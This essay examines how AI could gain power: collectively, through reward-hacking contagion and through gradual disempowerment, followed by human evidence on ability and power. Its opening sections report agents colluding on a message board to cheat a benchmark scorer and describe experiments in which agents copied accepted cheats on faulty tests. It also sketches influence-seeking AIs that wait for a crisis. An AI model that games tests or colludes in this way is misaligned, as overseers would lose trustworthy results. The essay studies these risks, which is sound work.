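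The agents also wasted much effort on a shared mistake. Within hours they had a simple way to cheat, but they inferred from the paper that introduced the benchmark that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the cheat would have worked. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Hundreds of near-identical agents gave one another little reason to doubt this belief about the scorer, though a more varied group might have made the same mistake after reading the same paper.

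The Cooperative AI Foundation points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 were also a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched. The incident therefore does not show that nine in ten AI agents will join an attack if others invite them. An online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, highlights one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

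The group depended throughout on other people's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators identified, and activity fell sharply. The investigators do not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access a day later. Karnofsky's scenario would require the agents to have computers that nobody else could shut down, and despite its numbers, the group had not secured any.

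### How cheating spreads

The agents on the message board had selected themselves, so the incident cannot show whether the group changed its members. Researchers can test this in an experiment, where they decide which agents see what. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In a team, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who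 saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. When Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Agents may treat the record as permission, or they may just learn from it a method that works. Both probably matter, since the same code spread much less when the record did not mark it as accepted.

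Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the recent code of six neighbours. He planted one cheat and 64 honest agents in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after he planted them to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

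Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In other cases the habit did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start.

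These results both support and weaken the collective view. Testing one instance on its own can badly underestimate what the same model will do in a group, which supports treating the group as a unit. But the agents in Vaid's networks were copying their neighbours, as people might follow one another across a lawn with a "keep off the grass" sign, rather than pursuing a shared goal. Warnings also slowed them down easily, which suggests that such a group would be hard to hold to a long secret plan.

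### When a group counts as one agent

A company is usually an agent, unlike a crowd crossing a lawn. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that an organised group can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members.

Suppose three directors each support launching a product only if they think it is both safe and profitable. Anna thinks it is safe but unprofitable, Ben thinks it is profitable but unsafe, and Carla thinks it is both. Anna and Ben would each vote against the launch. But if the board votes separately on safety and profitability, both win by two to one, and the company launches a product that most of its directors oppose. Predicting what the company will do therefore requires knowing its procedure as well as its directors' opinions.

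By Barak and Edelman's standard, a group has a goal if pursuing it is the simplest explanation of what the group does. The agents on the message board partly meet this standard. Some ruined their own tasks, which is hard to explain without referring to a group goal, and when the main coordinator became less active, others took on more of the work. But they also duplicated effort, came into conflict, and joined largely because each wanted to pass its own test, so they were perhaps only loosely unified. Patel's automated Google would be much more unified because every copy would receive the same set of plans.

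Where an AI's power comes from affects what people should try to make safe. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that each behave well alone can drift into collusion when they interact, so developers should align the whole group. For example, pricing agents for rival shops might each learn that undercutting the others brings retaliation, and all settle on high prices, even though each is serving its owner faithfully. The paper proposes giving groups of agents explicit rules, monitoring and penalties, much as competition law does for companies.

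### A rival to the single-mind view, or the same view?

Bostrom counted a sufficiently capable collective as a superintelligence, so Amodei's country of geniuses fits his definition. A commenter on Patel's post goes further and argues that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself, share weights and transfer memories. Patel says an automated firm would look from the outside "like a unified intelligence". If a million instances share everything they know and follow one plan, it matters little whether we call them a mind or a population.

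Karnofsky's argument adds something because it doesn't require any AI to be smarter than people. Someone who thinks intelligence brings little benefit beyond the human level can dispute Bostrom's superpowers on those grounds, but not the power of 300 million competent remote workers. However, Karnofsky has to assume that these workers cooperate, an assumption that isn't needed for a single AI. People who fear his scenario can therefore try to prevent cooperation by limiting how instances communicate, for example, or by using models from different companies, though neither measure would stop one very capable AI.

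Patel's automated firms are a more distinct alternative. They require no secret plan or shared hostility to people, and the AIs inside them may do exactly what their owners ask. A firm that wins customers also gets computers and legal protection in the ordinary way, which the agents on the message board never managed to do. Stopping instances from conspiring would not slow such a firm, since its customers would have chosen it.

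## Power without a power-holder

On the systemic view, people could lose control of the future without anyone seizing power, through millions of decisions that are mostly lawful and sensible. For example, an automated firm might win customers honestly, and a competitor might then automate to stay in business. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence without trying to take over.

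### Harm without a culprit

People often divide AI risk into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where an AI does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out structural risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures surrounding a technology. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. Its timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all, and some historians think this helped to start the war.

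A more recent case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that overly sensitive braking would make it look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have done the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the avalanche off.

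A month later, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described how AI could gradually take society off course. He starts from the claim that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. Suppose a city judges its policing AI by how many complaints the city receives. At first the AI sends patrols to the right streets. Later it finds that complaints also fall when people can't easily make them, or don't hear about the police's failures. Officials can correct the measure for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them, and they have to give that job to an AI that is itself judged by an imperfect measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer.

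Christiano's essay also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, since such systems have a good reason to perform well in training. They would behave usefully until a war or natural disaster left society unable to recover if they all stopped cooperating. In that version, AI systems do end up holding power. One reader argued that even the quieter version depends on force, because by then any effective army would consist of robots, and people who wanted to take back control could not.

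In an interview on AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. By then it would be too late to reverse the decision, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI and would oppose the reversal.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software that assists managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and other industries increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. These companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing harm. By the time people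 want to stop the companies, everyone depends on them. The web eventually uses up farmland and drinking water, which people need but machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Each version ends the same way, because competition pushes towards more automation whoever takes the next step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats Critch's concept as essentially the same as structural risk.

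An author can make any number of stories end the same way, so the retellings illustrate Critch's idea but don't confirm it. Some readers asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would let those shareholders run out of water. Critch answered that the board would at first meet the AI chief executive regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to make more decisions alone. The AI might warn that its decisions would then suit the board less well, but the board would tell it to go ahead. Every board would want the others to stop, but none could risk stopping first.

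Much depends on how far a company falls behind if it looks after people. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other spends a tenth of its growth on its owners' welfare and so grows by 9 per cent. After 50 years the first firm is about 1.6 times as large, but the second is still in business. If they grow by 100 and 90 per cent a year instead, the first ends up about 13 times as large. Critch accepts that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worries that in the early years, companies that ignore human welfare might pull ahead before anyone has agreed on limits.

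### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large social systems give people more or less what they want. People achieve this partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence without trying, because these systems don't work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

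In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Cafés sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers earn that money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money reaches workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. Expectations can speed up the shift to AI. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation won't train as a translator, which leaves fewer translators and gives companies another reason to use AI.

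Culture has also depended on people, since ideas could spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so an idea could spread without benefiting any human. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models now take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it survives partly because machines reproduce it easily.

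Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need encouraged rulers to build schools and extend political rights. They think schooling and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. A government that relied on AI for its revenue, administration and security would have less reason to invest in schooling and the rule of law.

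These systems might keep each other in check, for example if the state protects workers from the market. But companies can also use their wealth to influence the state and culture, as tobacco companies did when they used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. Measures that protect people can also make them vulnerable in new ways. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on the state. If it regulates AI-generated culture to protect them, it gains power over what they read and believe.

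Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities such as food, because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. The argument for relative disempowerment is stronger, since absolute disempowerment also requires governments and owners to let people go without things that a much richer economy could easily provide.

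### A state that no longer lives on wages

Taxes illustrate the argument. Suppose a country has a national income of 500 billion in its own currency, and its government takes a third of wages and a fifth of profits. Five AI firms gradually replace most workers, and the economy eventually doubles.

| Amounts in billions | Before AI | AI has replaced half of wages | AI has replaced most work |
|---|---|---|---|
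| Wages | 300 | 150 | 60 |
| Profits | 200 | 350 | 940 |
| Share of those profits earned by the five AI firms | 0 | 150 | 750 |
| Tax from wages | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Tax from profits | 40 | 70 | 188 |
| Total revenue | 140 | 120 | 208 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of wage earners stop work | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Revenue lost if one AI firm leaves | None | 5% | 14% |

At the start, the government needs a healthy, educated and reasonably willing workforce. A long strike would cost it a lot of money, so unions can bargain. In the middle column, revenue has fallen by a seventh just as more people need help. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that taxes on wages often pay for retirement and healthcare, so the money for supporting workers shrinks when they lose their jobs. Citizens still have considerable leverage because the government depends on them for over 40 per cent of its revenue.

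By the last column, the government has more money than ever and could pay everyone a generous income. But a strike would barely affect its budget, while any one of the five firms could seriously damage it by moving abroad. If a firm asks for weaker rules on AI or cheaper land for its data centres, ministers have a strong reason to agree. Schools and universities have become an expense that brings in little tax. Citizens also rely on the government for their income, so the government has gained leverage over them.

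They still have the vote, which does not depend on how much tax they pay. Pensioners earn little in wages, yet politicians court them because they turn out to vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from institutions that depend on other people's work, and that nobody knows how well elections would hold up if hardly anyone worked. That is a fair reply, but it means their argument depends on a situation that has never occurred.

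Many countries might not get the extra revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country such as the United Kingdom, which uses AI owned by foreign companies, and examines which taxes could capture those companies' profits. If the model's five firms recorded all their profits abroad, the government would collect only 58 billion, less than half of what it collected at the start.

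### What oil states suggest

Some governments already live on income that most citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil exporters. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and social elites loyal. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, makes the same comparison. It urges governments to pass such taxes while they still have a reason to care about citizens' needs.

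But oil doesn't always weaken citizens. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is. It continued to tax wages heavily and put much of the oil money into a public fund. Several Gulf states had ruling families before they had oil, so it is hard to tell how much of their politics oil explains. Some of those governments give citizens free healthcare and secure public jobs. This suggests that a government can treat people generously without giving them much say, which is close to relative disempowerment.

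The comparison may understate the danger from AI, because oil states still need human police, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments also usually own the oil under their territory, which can't be moved to a country with lower taxes, whereas AI firms can threaten to leave. A state that depends on taxes from these firms could therefore lose power to their owners even as it became less answerable to voters.

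### Slow decline and slow collapse

A society could lose its influence in this way without ever having a disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers a gradual process that does end in disaster. In its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over, causes an existential catastrophe.

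Her scenario, set in 2040, describes a collapse that nobody intends, although many of the people in it intend harm. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might survive any one of these problems. But if a major blackout came on top of all of them, people might not believe official instructions, and a government short of tax revenue might be slow to restore power.

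*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses Kasirzadeh's labels to divide systemic risk into decisive and accumulative kinds. The division is useful because systemic risks need not be slow. In the fastest of Critch's stories, automated trading organisations begin covering the planet with factories in their second year. Nobody is in charge of the process, but people have very little time to react.

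### Would honest AI advisers help?

Some people argue that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, every voter, official and shareholder could have an adviser that warned them when they were losing influence. They think few leaders would be foolish enough to hand over control completely, and that courts and elections could deal with the consequences if some did. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, similarly predicts that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. One participant in the online discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* says that "corrigible" AI, which helps people correct it, would solve the problem.

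Defenders of the gradual view point to climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and still haven't done enough. Honest advice can even speed up the process. An adviser might tell a café owner to automate her staff's jobs before her rivals do, and also warn her that the whole street will lose customers if every business does the same. She may believe the warning and still have to automate, unless the other owners agree to hold back.

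Advisers could help negotiate that agreement and check that everyone kept to it. Critch thinks research on this kind of bargaining would now do more good than additional work on getting AI to follow instructions. However, competition law often forbids companies from making such deals. The help may also come too late, because an AI that can help ordinary people outmanoeuvre powerful opponents may be good enough to replace most of those people. Advisers would help more if people were losing influence without noticing than if people saw what was happening but competition kept them from acting.

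### Does somebody always hold the power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the process would concentrate economic power among some humans rather than take it from all of them. If people own the AI, they also own its profits and decide how to spend them. AI might make most films and books, but paying customers would still choose which succeeded. The essay also predicts that people whom AI exploits will do visibly badly, so others will copy those who use it well.

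Wider ownership might then be enough to protect everyone else. People could hold shares in the whole economy through index funds, or the state could tax AI and distribute the money. Defenders of the gradual view answer that an index might miss the companies that mattered most during such rapid change, and that governments have often failed to respect property rights. They also doubt that ownership will guarantee control. Christiano, for example, imagines investors surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking their money has made a difference.

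The tax example favours the objection, at least for a time. By the last column, the owners of the five AI firms could bring down a government if they acted together, even though they gained that power through ordinary competition. Each owner has much less power alone, because one who stopped automating jobs would lose customers to the other four, and the country would end up in much the same position. The systemic view therefore explains how power moves better than it explains who ends up with it. Its claim that nobody is in charge is true only while the owners can't coordinate, or once they no longer understand what their firms are doing.

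Critch thinks these explanations are compatible. He compares them to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. A company's directors can be responsible for what they do even if competition makes it likely that someone else would have done it.

### How capable the AI would have to be

Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment needs no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no coordinated attempt to gain power. But they assume that AI eventually becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. "Gradual" describes the pace of change, not how capable the AI finally becomes.

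In a simple model from the paper, inspired by earlier economic simulations, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. This can happen because the remaining tasks become a bottleneck. If AI does nine tenths of an architect's work, each architect can finish many more buildings, and the remaining tenth becomes very valuable. Once AI can do that tenth too, the architect has no work left to sell.

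If real economies behave like this, partial automation could leave many workers with more leverage, and the country in the tax example might move from the first column to the last with little warning. People would have little reason to protest while their pay was rising. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar end point, in which AI has displaced people from every job that could support them. For this to happen, AI would have to do nearly everything people are paid to do, probably including physical work, but no AI would have to outthink humanity. Less capable systems can still cause structural harm, as Uber's car did.

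### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes matters worse but neglects feedback that would slow things down. He thinks it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour, for example, can cause a run on a healthy bank. The expectation of very advanced AI might therefore cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

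Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but he thinks most will be badly directed and that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that those who resist the pressure to use AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. Neither argument shows that the pressure to automate would be stronger than the resistance, and researchers cannot yet measure the two. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

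Some resistance has already begun. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* lists several American proposals to tax AI and support displaced workers. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the unit of text that AI models process, and the Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow included a similar tax in a plan to protect workers. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 per cent surcharge on AI usage fees, and Amodei has suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from AI models.

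Jedlička expects this kind of early reaction, and it has come while most people still have jobs and votes. But a tax that only replaced lost revenue would make the government rely on AI firms instead of workers, the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a tax on AI use would also make replacing people slightly more expensive. A high enough rate could keep more people in work, though a country that set one alone would risk losing business to others.

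## What human evidence says about ability and power

Researchers have measured how far cognitive ability leads to power among people. Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades the army gave nearly every young man a cognitive test. Economists and sociologists have since matched the scores with tax records, company registers and lists of election candidates to see what became of the men.

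### Swedish politicians and chief executives

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, studied men born between 1951 and 1980, about 90 per cent of whom went through enlistment. Most took the enlistment test at 18, before they could have gone to university. It covered problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical skills. Good results led to better military placements, so the men had a reason to try. The army reported scores on a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5. Each point is half a standard deviation, or roughly 7.5 IQ points. Psychologists also interviewed everyone who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score for traits such as perseverance, taking responsibility and tolerance of stress.

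| Occupation in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average earnings (thousands of kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives of firms with at least 250 staff | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

In Sweden, the average member of parliament has an IQ of about 110 and the average doctor about 118. Barak and Edelman used these figures when they compared chief executives with doctors. Swedish politicians are clearly more intelligent than the people they represent, but the country does not give power to its most intelligent citizens.

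Ability seems to help people rise within politics. Losing candidates for local councils had an average cognitive score of 5.5, compared with 5.9 for councillors. Parties also tended to put their more able members higher on the ballot. Family background could explain this if privileged children both score well and inherit political connections, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own brothers. The gap in cognitive scores between politicians and their brothers was still 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population.

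The study of Swedish politicians concludes that ability rises steadily with political power, but this is not quite true at the top. Mayors score lower than ordinary members of parliament even though, by the study's own account, Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential and municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (with assets of at least $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive tests and 92 per cent in the psychologists' interview, and was taller than 74 per cent.

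The interview score carried 58 per cent of the weight in predicting who would become a chief executive of any kind, compared with 31 per cent for cognitive ability and 12 per cent for height. An extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Height matters, but it seems less closely linked to power than reasoning is, at least in Swedish business.

Having the right traits was far from enough. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent of men for the three traits combined and in the top 0.1 per cent for pay. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 other corporate managers who had a better combination of traits than the median one and never got such a job during the seven years. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still almost 10 times as much after Adams and colleagues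 adjusted for the traits. Men who ran a firm their family had founded or they had inherited did not have to be picked from a field of candidates, and they scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than the heads of non-family firms.

### Whether ability still matters among top earners

Earnings are only a rough guide to power, but governments record them for nearly everyone, so researchers can study even the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, followed 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected something like this because they theorised that family background and early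 luck matter more than ability once people are successful. Linköping University (2023) adds that ability did not explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament.

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) uses similar records from Finland and finds no plateau. The Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same for the lower 90 per cent of earners, but in the top tenth the Swedish curve flattens and the Finnish one gets steeper. Terviö later extended the work to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using records of over 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), Norway looks very like Finland. Some men with high scores earned very little, but men with the lowest scores were almost absent from the top, so some ability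 seems necessary for top earnings but doesn't guarantee them.

Terviö could not explain why Sweden differs. The two countries may divide high earners' income differently between wages and returns on capital, or Swedes who later became rich may have tried less hard on the test. Even in Sweden, Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose steadily with their traits, though the traits explained little of the variation. The plateau therefore may not be a general rule. The studies agree more on the level of ability at the top than on the slope. In all three countries, the average man in the top 1 per cent is bright but not extraordinary.

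### Why the most powerful are seldom the cleverest

Ability could be a fairly strong cause of power even though the most powerful people are not geniuses.

Suppose cognitive ability and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The best guess for someone's position on one scale, measured in standard deviations from the average, is then 0.3 times their position on the other. The most powerful person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, so the best guess for that person's ability is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4 standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of about 121, which millions of people match or exceed.

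The same rule applies when predicting power from intelligence. The most intelligent person in a million has an IQ of about 171, but their expected power is 1.4 standard deviations above average. That puts them only in about the top 8 per cent for power, behind nearly 80,000 others in that million.

| Correlation between ability and power | Expected IQ of the most powerful person in a million | Expected rank in power of the cleverest person in a million |
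|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 | Top 32% |
| 0.3 | 121 | Top 8% |
| 0.5 | 136 | Top 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 164 | Top 0.001% |

At a correlation of 0.3, ability accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in power (0.3 squared). The other 91 per cent includes family, ambition, charm and timing, and anyone who gets to the very top has probably been extremely fortunate in these. People with an IQ of 171 are so rare that hardly any of them will also have been that fortunate.

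Ability would still make a big difference to a person's chances. Under the same assumptions, someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 1 in 150,000 chance of reaching the one-in-a-million level of power, which is about 20 times the chance for someone with an IQ of 100 (about 1 in 3.2 million).

A correlation of 0.3 is also realistic. The median large-company chief executive in Sweden is about 3.1 standard deviations above average in pay and 0.95 in cognitive ability. Dividing 0.95 by 3.1 gives an estimated correlation of 0.31. This estimate is rough because pay isn't the same as power, and companies don't choose chief executives based on their salary. A correlation also doesn't prove that ability leads to power, although the comparison of politicians with their brothers makes that more likely.

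Unexceptional leaders are therefore good evidence that the correlation is well below 0.9, but not that it is close to zero. Among people, other things probably matter more than intelligence, but that doesn't mean intelligence is unimportant.

### Beyond the human range

This evidence doesn't show what a mind far above the human range could do. The Swedish test gives everyone with an IQ above about 126 a 9, so it can't distinguish between very clever people. A plateau among men with an average score of around 7 is weak evidence about a man with an IQ of 170, and even weaker evidence about a machine.

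Extending the line gives very different answers depending on its shape. If power kept rising with ability at the rate in the example, an AI with average luck and connections would match the most powerful person in a million once its ability was about 16 standard deviations above the human mean. That would be an IQ of about 340, which has no clear meaning because IQ compares people with other people and nobody has come near it. The AI would need less ability if the line got steeper, as it does among top earners in Finland, but no amount would be enough if the line went flat, as it does in Sweden.

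A correlation also depends on how much people differ in the trait being measured. Almost every man in the Swedish records could talk, so the ability to talk would barely correlate with becoming a mayor, although no one could do the job without language. People differ much less from one another in cognitive ability than they do from chimpanzees, whereas their wealth and connections vary enormously. Studies of people may therefore badly underestimate what a very large difference in cognitive ability could do.

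But the men also shared advantages that an AI might lack. They could own property, sign contracts and stand for office, and other Swedes accepted them as fellow citizens. Nearly all of them had these advantages, so we can't tell from the records how much they mattered. An AI with no legal rights might start far below anyone in the sample, and might need a great deal of extra intelligence to make up the difference. Someone who expects superintelligence to be powerful can't dismiss the human evidence as too narrow and then assume that an AI would have a human's legal and social standing.

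### Test scores and the wealth of nations

In his 2015 book *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones argued that a country may gain more from its citizens' ability than the citizens do themselves. He estimates that an extra IQ point goes with about 1 per cent more pay for an individual, while an extra point in a country's average IQ goes with around 6 per cent more income per head. Jones thinks people who score higher on tests tend to save more, cooperate more and make their colleagues more productive, so much of the benefit goes to others.

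The often-cited contrast between IQ's modest correlation with income among individuals and its strong correlation among nations proves very little, because it could appear even if nobody's ability helped anyone else. Suppose each person's income depended only on their own ability and a lot of luck. In a country of ten million, good and bad luck would almost cancel out, so average income would follow average ability closely even though individual incomes did not. Jones's comparison of 1 per cent with 6 per cent is better evidence, because averaging removes luck but doesn't increase how much income rises with ability.

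His data are a bigger problem. Many of the national averages come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who used some small and unrepresentative samples and filled gaps with figures from neighbouring countries. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed test results from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average more than ten points higher than Lynn and Vanhanen's. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. International school tests have better samples, and countries that do well on them also tend to have faster economic growth, but these tests partly measure how good the schools are.

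Prosperity may also raise test scores. In Finland, according to Terviö, the average army score rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 shortly before the army reset its scale in 1996, on a test that had hardly changed. That rise, about 6 IQ points in some 14 years, was much too fast to be genetic. Schooling, health or some other feature of Finnish life must have caused it, and rich countries can afford more of most of these. Institutions matter as well. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and South Koreans are now many times richer than North Koreans.

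Jones is probably right that able people benefit those around them, since an engineer is more productive among other good engineers. The size of this effect is very uncertain. If it is large, an economy that added millions of capable AIs could become much more powerful without any single AI becoming so, and whoever governed or owned that economy would gain most.

### Group intelligence in the laboratory

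Psychologists have looked for something like a hive mind in small groups. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, published by Anita Woolley and colleagues in 2010. Groups of three worked on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas, negotiation and setting priorities. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation. IQ tests give a similar result for individuals. Woolley's team called the factor collective intelligence, or *c*.

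A group's collective intelligence, *c*, correlated only weakly with its members' average IQ (0.15) and with the IQ of its cleverest member (0.19). Groups scored higher if everyone spoke about equally often, and if members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. In a follow-up by the same team, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, skill at reading emotions predicted *c* equally well in groups that communicated only by typing. On this evidence, how a group works together matters much more than its members' ability.

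Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples of groups, seven of them from researchers without links to Woolley. Every attempt by Woolley and her associates to find *c* succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Across eight samples, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with group performance on a separate task. The correlation for members' average IQ was 0.06, but this was based on only five samples. Three earlier and broader reviews had put it at about 0.28, so *c* may predict group performance no better than members' average IQ does.

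Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, who ran some of the independent studies, concluded that members' average IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. A later analysis of 1,356 groups by Woolley and her collaborators again found a single factor, but it left out other researchers' tests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 groups of Australian students, too few to settle the matter, and found two factors that resembled the distinction between knowledge and reasoning in individual intelligence.

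The safest conclusion is that good organisation helps groups, but nobody has shown that it can replace able members. The groups studied had two to six people and worked together for a couple of hours at most. A company or a government has years to develop rules, records and a division of labour, so its abilities could depend much less on how able its members are.

### Culture and the number of minds

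The cultural account of human dominance credits knowledge accumulated over thousands of years more than individual brains. In a 2007 experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from others. This supports the cultural account, but it doesn't show that adults' advantage over other apes comes entirely from learning from others, because a toddler's reasoning still has years to develop.

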